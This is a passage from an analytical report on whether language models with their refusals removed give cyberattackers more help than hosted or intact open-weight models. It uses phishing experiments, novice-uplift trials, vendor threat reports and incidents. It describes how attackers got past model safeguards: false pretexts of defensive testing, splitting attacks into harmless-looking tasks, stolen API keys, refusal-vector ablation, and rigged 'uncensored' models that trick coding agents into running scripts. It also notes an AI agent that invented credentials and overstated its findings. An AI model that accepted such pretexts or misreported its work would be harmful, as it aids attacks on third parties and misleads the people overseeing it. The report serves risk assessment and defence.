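No published study appears to compare an intact and a stripped model on getting past real security products, so the claim that stripping enables evasion is an inference. Orr's requests did not cover evasion as a subject, and Halloran's published totals don't separate it from other kinds of attack.

### Targeting

There is better evidence that AI helps attackers deceive people. Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. Tailoring takes research on each victim as well as a believable text, which used to be too much work to do for thousands of people.

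Refusals do little to stop models from researching phishing targets. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a system in which one hosted model, GPT-4o, searched the web for information about a person and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote that person an email. None of the models they tried refused to research someone. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent, though participants had made the search easier by stating their university and field when they signed up.

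The models refused to write the emails when the request called them phishing, but most complied when it did not. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate one differ only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also block ordinary emails.

In one study, researchers emailed 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, who had agreed to receive what they thought was targeted marketing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular phishing training. The researchers looked up each person using only an email address, and ran open-weight models on their own hardware, as an attacker who wanted secrecy might. The table shows how many recipients clicked.

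| Email | 101 volunteers | 7,741 university staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| By human experts | 54% | 24.2% |
| Cost of one AI-personalised email | about 4 cents | about 3 cents |

The volunteers' rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life, because the volunteers expected emails from the researchers. The staff's rates are probably too low, because the university trained its staff regularly and had warned them a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. Each group of volunteers had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54 percent could be anywhere from about 35 to 70 percent.

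The human-written emails differ too. In the smaller experiment, the experts wrote one message that suited all 25 people in their group. In the larger one, a senior researcher spent five minutes looking up each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each.

Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.7, but most of the people who got generic emails were staff with no public information online, whereas everyone who got a personalised email had some. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had public information. Depending on how much they had, their click rates were 7.6, 7.2 and 5.6 percent for the AI-written generic email and 3.3, 6.1 and 5.3 percent for the human-written one. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.

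More information about the targets did not make the emails more effective either. People with a little public information clicked 12.7 percent of the time and those with a moderate amount 12.1 percent, but those with the most clicked only 6.3 percent. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models were given long profiles, they paraphrased and drifted from the facts, which made the emails vaguer.

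In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about the reader's job. Each extra level raised the rating by a modest 2.4 points out of 100. Details that matched the reader's routine made a message more convincing, while wrong or vague details made it look fake. The workers knew the emails were simulated, so the ratings measure how plausible the emails seemed, not whether people would click.

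Cost matters more than persuasiveness in phishing. At 3 cents an email and a 10 percent click rate, each click cost Czybik and colleagues about 30 cents. The human researcher spent about 29 minutes on each. In their test, the university's commercial filters flagged one of 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

Stripping contributed little to any of this. Hosted models did the research and the writing in the smaller experiment. Czybik and colleagues used unmodified models from Meta and DeepSeek to gather information and build profiles, though in a small trial ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did. Only the model that wrote the emails, from Microsoft's Phi family, had further training, on made-up profiles and matching phishing emails. GPT-4o, a hosted model, wrote those training emails. The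 training was meant to improve the structure of the model's text, but it may also have weakened its refusals. Orr cites earlier research in which as few as ten harmful examples were enough to overwrite a model's safety training. The Czybik study seems to be the closest that any large field experiment has come to testing a stripped model.

Some hosted models have since become stricter. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) gave six models 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. The other four, which included the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied at least 70 percent of the time with one or more of the four styles of request. The researchers then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them clicked on a link.

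*GuardPhish* (2026) also found that intact open-weight models often wrote phishing material when given 800 such requests across eight models, even when the same models could recognise phishing when asked to classify it. So when a hosted model refuses, an attacker can often use an open-weight model without stripping it.

Ordinary models refuse requests for phishing code more often than requests for phishing text. Orr asked five of them for things like fake login pages, and before he stripped them, none answered more than 14 out of 100 requests. A fake login page for a named bank is more obviously malicious than a conference invitation. This is the only part of targeting where stripping has a large measured effect on compliance, though here too nobody tested whether the pages worked.

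### Which kind of help depends most on refusals?

Removing refusals helps attackers less with targeting than with malware or evasion, because victim research and phishing emails easily pass as ordinary work. Recruiters look people up, and conference organisers write to strangers.

Attackers can present evasion requests as security testing, and that cover story got GLM-5.3 to comply with a malicious request most of the time. Hosted providers probably restrict this help to approved testers, so the attacker's most likely alternative is an open-weight model with its refusals intact, which may well agree. Refusals matter more for evasion than for targeting, but the attacker would still need to test whether the evasion works.

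Refusals hinder attackers most when they want malware, even though Orr's intact models answered more malware requests than phishing requests. An attacker can reword a request for a phishing email and get the same email, but ransomware has no innocent version, so an attacker who hides its purpose also has to leave out part of what the program does.

Even here, single questions in a chat, which are all that Orr tested, may exaggerate the effect of refusals. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) gave 28 harmful tasks to an intact Llama model, which refused all of them in a chat. With tools to carry out the tasks, the same model completed 18 and refused only 7. After the researchers removed its refusals, it failed or refused only 2. Judging by the chat alone, removing refusals would seem to unlock nearly every task, but with tools it raised the number completed from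 18 to 26. The tasks covered many kinds of harm, so malware could differ, but the result supports the suspicion that models refuse less in the middle of a job than when answering a question.

A skilled programmer can also avoid refusals by dividing malware into parts that each have ordinary uses, such as encrypting files, and joining them afterwards. A stripped model gives that programmer little more than convenience. Someone who can't divide the work this way needs a model that will write the whole program, so they must remove a model's refusals or find a model without them. They are also the least able to tell whether the program works or to fix it.

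## What could attackers use instead, and does it depend on their skill?

An attacker whose request a model refuses has other ways to get the work done, so a model with its refusals removed helps only as far as it improves on the best of them. A teenager with a laptop probably has a different best alternative from a criminal gang or a military unit, so the same model could help one of them a great deal and another hardly at all.

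### The alternatives

The table compares a stripped model with the main alternatives. The last column covers only who might notice the attacker's preparations, because an attack using any of these options can be detected once it reaches the victim's network.

| Option | Ability | Price | Effort | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, false pretext | Strongest AI, but filters block much exploit work | Up to $200 a month, much less for a stolen account | Rewording requests, replacing accounts | The provider, which keeps logs and bans accounts |
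| Intact open-weight model, run privately | Some months behind | Hardware or rented servers | Setting it up, rewording openly malicious requests | Nobody sees the requests |
| Stripped open-weight model, run privately | Same or slightly lower | Same | Setting it up | Nobody sees the requests |
| Existing attack software | Good against the flaws it was written for | Often free | Learning to use it | Security products that recognise it |
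| Criminal service | Depends on the seller | A fee or a share of the proceeds | Little technical work | The seller, who may keep customer records |
| Human expertise | Best on hard or unusual targets | About $60 an hour for a legitimate professional | Years of learning, or finding someone to trust | Accomplices |

Attackers can still get useful help from a hosted model by hiding the purpose of their requests, and a stolen account costs little. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says Google's threat researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent. The most expensive subscriptions cost $200 a month, so the largest discount would bring the price down to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, so a ban would interrupt their customers' work but add little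 expense.

Attackers can also buy software that runs on stolen AI accounts. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering an automated hacking tool whose buyers supply stolen keys, the codes that let a program use someone's AI account. The seller doesn't run a model, and the owner of each key pays for the attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that this arrangement gets around the provider's safety training. But a stolen key only changes who pays and whose name is on the account, so the model should refuse the same requests as before, unless the key belongs to a verified customer with looser filters.

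Attack software was helping unskilled people long before AI did. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, notes that most automated cyber tools have historically needed little computing power. But a ready-made exploit works only against the flaw it was written for, and someone who can't program can't adapt it to another.

Criminal services go further and do part of the attack for the customer. De Gregorio notes that phishing kits and ransomware platforms had already made it much easier for less skilled criminals to get started. A working ransomware service is probably more useful to a beginner than untested code from a model with its refusals removed, which weakens the case that such models help much with malware. Buying from criminals has risks, though. Earlier this year, a breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed the emails, payment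 data and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security.

Skilled people are still a strong alternative. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps by itself. Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, and each person found at least one that gave control of a system. The researchers' own agent, which used hosted models, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

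Some versions of that agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, though the version that came second may have cost more. The agent reported more false findings than the people did. Everyone worked with the university's permission while its IT staff watched, so the experiment can't show whether people or agents are better at staying hidden.

### What bans, logs and refusals cost

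Running a model privately avoids bans and provider logs whether or not its refusals have been removed, so the only advantage of removing them is that the model no longer refuses requests. This advantage can be measured by the time refusals take up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models uplift by linking an attacker's chance of success to the time they invest, with safeguards adding to the effort each harmful request takes. Its worked example concerns biology, but the approach also applies to cyber attacks. If refusals waste half an hour of an eight-hour attempt, removing them gives the attacker about half an hour more to work. If no rewording gets an answer, the benefit of removing refusals is however much the answer helps the attacker.

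Attackers who use a hosted model also risk more than a ban and the price of a new account. Anthropic has banned some accounts and also reported them, so a provider's records can lead investigators to a person. An attacker who runs a model privately avoids that risk, but may still leave records on their own computer. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompts to tools such as Claude Code and Gemini that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected from the attackers' own machines.

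Refusals hinder attackers most in automated work, where nobody is there to reword a request. Two of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested refused the task at the start and found nothing. The same models never refused in the researchers' own agent, so an attacker might only need a different agent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares the costs of AI agents on security tasks, ends an attempt at the first refusal its software detects and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. Real attackers could restart, but they would still lose hours if an unattended job stopped overnight.

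How much refusals hinder an attacker depends on the job. An attacker who wants a thousand phishing emails and gets refusals on 2 percent of them still has 980. A single refusal can stop an intrusion in which each step depends on the last. But refusals were rare in agent tests of models from around the end of 2025. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that six of the models it tested refused at most 5 percent of offensive tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 13 percent of the hard tasks, which asked for scouting and a plan instead of an actual test.

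Hosted models have since become much less dependable for unverified users. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was passing cybersecurity queries to an older model, and OpenAI had built protections into GPT-5.6 Sol to block cyber work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. An open model with its refusals removed is therefore more dependable than a hosted one, but it is more dependable than an unmodified open-weight model mainly when the instructions reveal a malicious purpose.

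Removing refusals would not keep a model from giving up on an attack for other reasons. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) analyses 400 automated attacks by four models. Three of the models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had no refusals, but the study also tracked runs in which a model gave up within three rounds.

### What an attacker gives up by leaving hosted models

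The best hosted models are several months ahead of open-weight ones in hacking skill, but their filters stop ordinary customers from using much of that skill. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model with its refusals removed probably loses little on exploit writing, which the hosted models' filters block anyway. They lose more on permitted work, such as finding flaws in source code, unless they keep using a hosted model for that.

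Hardware is a bigger obstacle, at least for the largest models. The largest Llama has 405 billion parameters, so it takes up about 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or about 200 at half a byte. Consumer graphics cards hold 32 gigabytes or less. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed fits easily on one card, but it is far less skilled than the models that can break into a simulated company network.

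Most attackers who want a strong open-weight model will therefore need someone else's computers. They can rent servers from a company that will have a customer record but normally won't read the requests. They can also buy access from a reseller. Help Net Security reports that one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for a GLM model, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. But a reseller can log requests, and the buyer has to accept whichever version of the model it runs.

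Other attackers steal the computing power. According to LB.ua, criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models, much as earlier hackers used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One such group was a Chinese espionage team. This saves money, but the attackers then have a second break-in to hide, and a large model running on a company's servers is likely to show up on its bill.

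### Trials with people

No published trial seems to have given people a model with its refusals removed and compared it with their other options. The available trials compare people who have ordinary AI models with people who have none, so they measure how much AI helps different kinds of user, but not how much of that help depends on removing refusals.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial, which the British AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people of differing skill three attack exercises. Half had hosted models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. Most of the differences between the groups in completing a whole attack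 were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the two harder exercises, with or without AI.

On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. If novices made up about half the sample, the novice comparison had only about 40 people on each side, and chance alone could produce a difference nearly that large. AI helped novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, but was less useful for carrying out the later steps.

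In the trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals slowed these people down, but the trial did not include a group using AI without refusals, so nobody knows how many more would have finished.

A smaller trial found a clearer benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. But when the researchers analysed the tasks separately and pooled the results, a person with the code had a 59 percent chance of beating a person without it. The interval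 for that estimate was 46 to 72 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected if the code had no effect.

On average, weaker performers in that trial closed 47 percent of the gap to the best performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time regardless of help. The trial is still more useful for measuring uplift than one in which the comparison group has nothing, because its comparison group had internet access.

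*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in reverse engineering, which both attackers and defenders need. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two puzzles, with AI help on one chosen at random. With that help, the novices' understanding of the programs rose by about 98 percent and reached the level of the experts, who gained almost nothing. False answers from the AI sometimes set the experts back, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

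A contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggested the opposite. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that AI raised output 4.1-fold for elite teams and 1.4-fold across all teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less skilled teams. Teams chose whether to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

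The two results may both be right. Basque and colleagues measured how well people understood a program, and novices have much more to gain there than experts. Hack The Box measured how many puzzles teams solved in three days, and a skilled team can run several agents and quickly spot when one goes wrong. AI may give beginners new abilities and help experts get more done.

### Whether beginners gain most

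In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the best state agencies, and estimated the harm each would do with and without AI. Estimated harm rose with AI in seven of the nine, and most in amateur phishing. Apart from that, SaferAI found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI.

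These estimates are uncertain. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the others. The models also assessed the ransomware scenario, and there the human experts expected a much larger increase than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

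The argument that beginners gain most from removing refusals is that a skilled attacker can make a request look like ordinary work, while a beginner asks bluntly and is refused. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 24-hour hacking contest at a university, gives this some support. Several of the 41 participants called the AI's safety restrictions the most frustrating part of using it. Autonomous agents that the researchers ran on the same challenges did not have the same problems. The researchers suggest that many participants did not understand what had gone wrong or why.

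The counterargument is that beginners can't use the answers. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from the contest and found that novices wrote vague requests, repeated them in the hope of a better answer and ended up with errors. The participants' requests limited the results more often than the model's reasoning did. RAND's novices got through the opening questions with AI, but nearly all failed the harder exercises. A model without refusals would have answered these novices more readily, but they would probably still have failed.

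But agents have made this reply much weaker in 2026, because an agent runs its own code, reads the error and tries again. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with two Anthropic models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6, on the exercises from the RAND trial. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge. Participants in the original trial had eight hours.

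The researchers did this themselves, so it did not test novices. One model also had an easier task because it used progress that another model had left on the target. Still, the result agrees with others. The best agent in Tang and colleagues' contest would have come second among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that 93 percent of the models the security company Forescout tested in 2025 failed to develop an exploit, while half of the 2026 models produced a simple one by themselves.

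The effect on the value of stripping is easiest to see by adding the user to the earlier formula:

chance of success ≈ compliance rate × model's skill × user's ability to turn the answer into a result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers correctly 60 percent of the time when it complies, and that removing its refusals raises its compliance with a beginner's blunt requests from 20 to 100 percent. If the beginner can use only one in ten correct answers, removing refusals raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points. If an agent does the work and eight in ten correct answers lead to a result, the increase is about 38 points.

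However, RAND's agents were hosted models with their refusals intact, and the researchers' simple instructions were enough. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and never refused to develop exploits in CAISI's test, so a beginner could probably get similar results from an intact open-weight model as long as the instructions don't mention a crime. Removing refusals helps a beginner who does mention one, or who wants something malicious by nature, such as ransomware.

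That beginner also has to get a strong stripped model running, and Sperisen and colleagues think that even installing Claude Code may daunt some non-technical people. Websites that sell access to stripped models remove this difficulty, but their operators can see the requests. The people who gain most are therefore probably a fairly narrow group who have enough technical skill to run such a model but not enough to do without it. If AI helps novices mainly by getting them started, stripped models may also help some beginners who would otherwise give up after an early refusal.

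### Organised criminals

Criminal groups can buy attack software and stolen accounts, and hire people with the skills they lack. They care about cost per victim and about keeping operations running, so they have good reason to want a model that no provider can take away. Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on the forums it followed. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some members modify models themselves to remove refusals.

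These groups have not abandoned hosted models, though, despite a Russian news headline about hackers boycotting the main services en masse (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*). Getting models to ignore their safety rules was the most discussed AI topic on the forums Bitsight followed, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters over the period, although what people discuss may differ from what they use. The trade in stolen accounts also suggests that criminals still want access to hosted models.

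A group with a competent programmer can get most technical work from an open-weight model that still has its refusals by leaving the purpose of the work out of the instructions. Removing refusals saves that programmer some time on every job and makes the model more dependable when it works unattended. It probably helps most with tasks whose content reveals their purpose, such as modifying ransomware, though a group that already has working ransomware needs less of this help. The price of running models matters less to criminals than to their victims. *Tipping the Scales* argues that attackers can spend heavily on a few chosen targets, while defenders may not be able to afford the best AI across all their systems.

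Experience also helps a group direct its agents. Calcalistech reports that in tests on ten scenarios based on well-known security incidents, agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did far worse when they had to choose targets and priorities themselves. Removing a model's refusals doesn't supply that judgment, so an experienced criminal group is likely to get more out of the model than a beginner would.

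### State teams

The best state teams have the least to gain from refusal removal. They have their own exploit developers, can pay for hardware, and could remove a model's refusals or train it further themselves, so it makes almost no difference to them whether somebody else has already published a stripped version. In Murray and colleagues' model of espionage by top state agencies, AI reduced the expected harm. The simulated experts lowered several estimates slightly, on the grounds that current tools would cause friction and might mislead their users, and together these small cuts had a large effect. Part of the reduction is a statistical artefact, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

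These teams gain much more from running a model privately than from removing its refusals. A spy agency that queries a foreign company's model gives the company, and possibly the company's government, a record of what the agency is interested in. Running an open-weight model privately avoids this, even if the model refuses some requests.

Some governments are only starting to build such teams, and they may have money for hardware but few experts. A strong open-weight model could help them considerably, as it helps a small criminal group, and removing its refusals would save their less experienced staff from having to reword requests. Even for these governments, most of the gain would come from the model's capabilities and from running it privately.

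## What do known attacks show about the models attackers use?

Investigators reconstructing real attacks have so far rarely found models with their refusals removed. These models should turn up more often if they gave attackers much more help than the alternatives. The best-documented attacks used hosted models, and a few pieces of malware used open-weight models with their refusals intact. No published account seems to show a stripped model doing a substantial part of an attacker's work in 2026. But private use leaves few traces, so the known cases are a skewed sample.

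### An espionage campaign that needed a cover story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) identifies the group as Chinese and state-sponsored and calls it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

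Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude's trained refusals were an obstacle at first. The operators got past them by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. This worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, and the company banned the accounts as it found them.

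With a model whose refusals had been removed, the group wouldn't have needed to lie, but the lying seems to have taken little effort. Running a model privately would have prevented the bans, whether or not its refusals had been removed. Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. Neither removing refusals nor running the model privately would have fixed this problem.

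Switching to an open-weight model in 2025 would also have left the group with a less capable model, but by mid-2026 GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released after the campaign on AISI's short tasks. A group with the same cover story could probably run a similar operation today on an open-weight model with its refusals intact, and no provider could ban the group.

### Hosted models in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Five groups used Claude to attack other organisations' systems:

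| Group | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had flagged | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang (GTG-50014) | Searched for exposed credentials, then explored victims' systems and copied data | Data of about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier |
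| Chinese-speaking espionage group (GTG-10007) | Looked for unknown flaws in security products, wrote exploits, scouted government networks | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Russian-speaking criminals (GTG-50020) | Attacked AI companies to steal their access keys | About 30 companies in four days |
| One French-speaking political activist (GTG-50029) | Developed an exploit, built a search engine for stolen personal data | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

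All five groups used a hosted model that still had its refusals, so refusals did not prevent operations of this size. But Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused these groups or how they worded their requests. It also chose the cases as the most notable it had found. An attacker who gave up after a few refusals would not appear on such a list, so the cases can't show how many attacks refusals stopped.

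Three of the groups used stolen keys for at least some of their work, and the activist used them for an entire month-long campaign. Until the owner or the provider notices, a stolen key gives the user of a hosted model some of the secrecy of a private one, because the account is in someone else's name.

The Russian espionage group used Claude to help its malware evade detection. The group's software checked whether security products had detected the malware, and if they had, Claude changed and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Evasion is laborious because it takes repeated testing, and this group got a hosted model to do much of that work. Anthropic gives no success rate and claims only that such a loop could in theory outpace defenders. It notes that Microsoft had described in July how the group reached victims through hotel networks, so part of the case has a source other than Anthropic.

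The Chinese-speaking group similarly used agents to examine the software of network equipment and test candidate exploits on copies in a laboratory. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws. Two of the operators were undergraduates studying computing. One had already interned at a security company, so they were not beginners, but few people would have expected students to produce exploits at that rate.

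*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also shows heavy use of hosted models, in a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 84 percent used it for some form of evasion. Only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered.

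So these attackers most often sought the same help from a hosted model that people expect to get from models with their refusals removed. But the counts come from summaries of each account's activity and don't separate the work Claude did from any requests it refused. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic probably finds it easier to recognise someone writing malware than someone moving through a network, which can look like an authorised test.

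Hosted models have also become stricter since then. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this, though Fable was on sale for only the last few months of the period the report covers.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that attackers had gained a little efficiency and that the models refused once requests became clearly malicious, according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. GTG-1002, active at about the same time on a competitor's model, succeeded by keeping its requests from looking clearly malicious. OpenAI's account could miss similar attacks, because a company can only count refusals of requests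 it recognises as malicious.

Many of the requests that OpenAI has found in scams and propaganda give a model little reason to refuse, even when stated plainly. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts behind a propaganda operation asked for code to automate logins to social media.

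When models refused, users often had other ways to continue. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator, apparently the same one, used more than one AI model. Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. These cases concern propaganda, where weaker text is often good enough, but a refusal would be harder to work around for someone who can't write an exploit.

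Google Threat Intelligence Group also found mostly gains in speed. Its February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. The May edition (2026) describes a shift towards using AI on an industrial scale.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Some malware contacts an AI model after infecting a computer and then runs the code that comes back. That code is not in the file a scanner inspects, which can make the malware harder to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in live operations, including tools that change their behaviour as they run. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some malware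 families requested source code for particular tasks from Gemini, Google's hosted model.

LameHug is the clearest case of attackers using an open-weight model. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that attackers had emailed this malware to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents.

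The attackers used the standard release of Alibaba's model through Hugging Face's online service, so they had neither removed its refusals nor run it privately. They didn't need to remove the refusals, because administrators ask for commands like these every day. The attackers' purpose was clear only from the whole program, which they never sent to the model.

PromptLock came closer to using a private model for something openly harmful. In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced it as ransomware that used the smaller of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, running locally, to write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. ESET had not seen it in a real attack, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype. PromptLock was not an attack, but it shows that an open-weight model with its refusals intact can write the parts of ransomware when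 asked for them one at a time.

LameHug's requests to its model were fixed in advance, so an attacker could test each one on a model with its refusals intact and keep only the wording that worked before releasing the malware. Removing refusals helps attackers more when malware has to write its own requests on a victim's machine, because it runs unattended and no one is there to reword a request the model refuses.

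### Chatbots sold as unrestricted

People also sell chatbots on criminal forums that supposedly answer anything. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. GPT-J was far weaker than the hosted models of the time, and its developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests.

Other sellers later took over the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under that name and found that one ran on Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had changed the instructions given to the models before each conversation, and may also have trained the models further. Someone who buys a chatbot like the Grok version is mainly paying for a ready-made way around an ordinary hosted model's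 refusals.

De Gregorio also mentions Xanthorox AI, a service that appeared on criminal forums in early 2025. Its makers reportedly built it for offensive hacking and to run on private infrastructure. If that is accurate, it is closer to a model stripped of its refusals than the later versions of WormGPT were. But De Gregorio doesn't say whether anyone outside the business had checked these claims, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

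People who buy access through resellers can't be sure which model they are using either. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A forum post praising a model bought through a reseller is therefore poor evidence that the poster was using that model.

### Where stripped models have appeared

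In the confirmed November 2026 intrusion at Prime Intellect, the intruder planted a model stripped of its refusals. Prime Intellect does not report that the model helped with the break-in, and gives no motive. The company found no evidence that the intruder had recorded customers' requests. Anyone who only wanted a model without refusals could have downloaded the same copy, so the intruder probably wanted to affect the company or its customers.

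Other criminals use models with their refusals removed as bait. The security company malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect the computers of people who ran them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two hid a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer, and three tricked AI coding agents into downloading and running a script. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. The three aimed at coding agents, which all had "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names, accounted for 482 of those downloads.

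The criminals evidently expected people to look for hacking models without refusals, but the downloads don't show that any of those people attacked anyone. An attacker who downloads a model without refusals from an unknown account also risks becoming the victim of a trap like this one, and a beginner is unlikely to inspect the file first.

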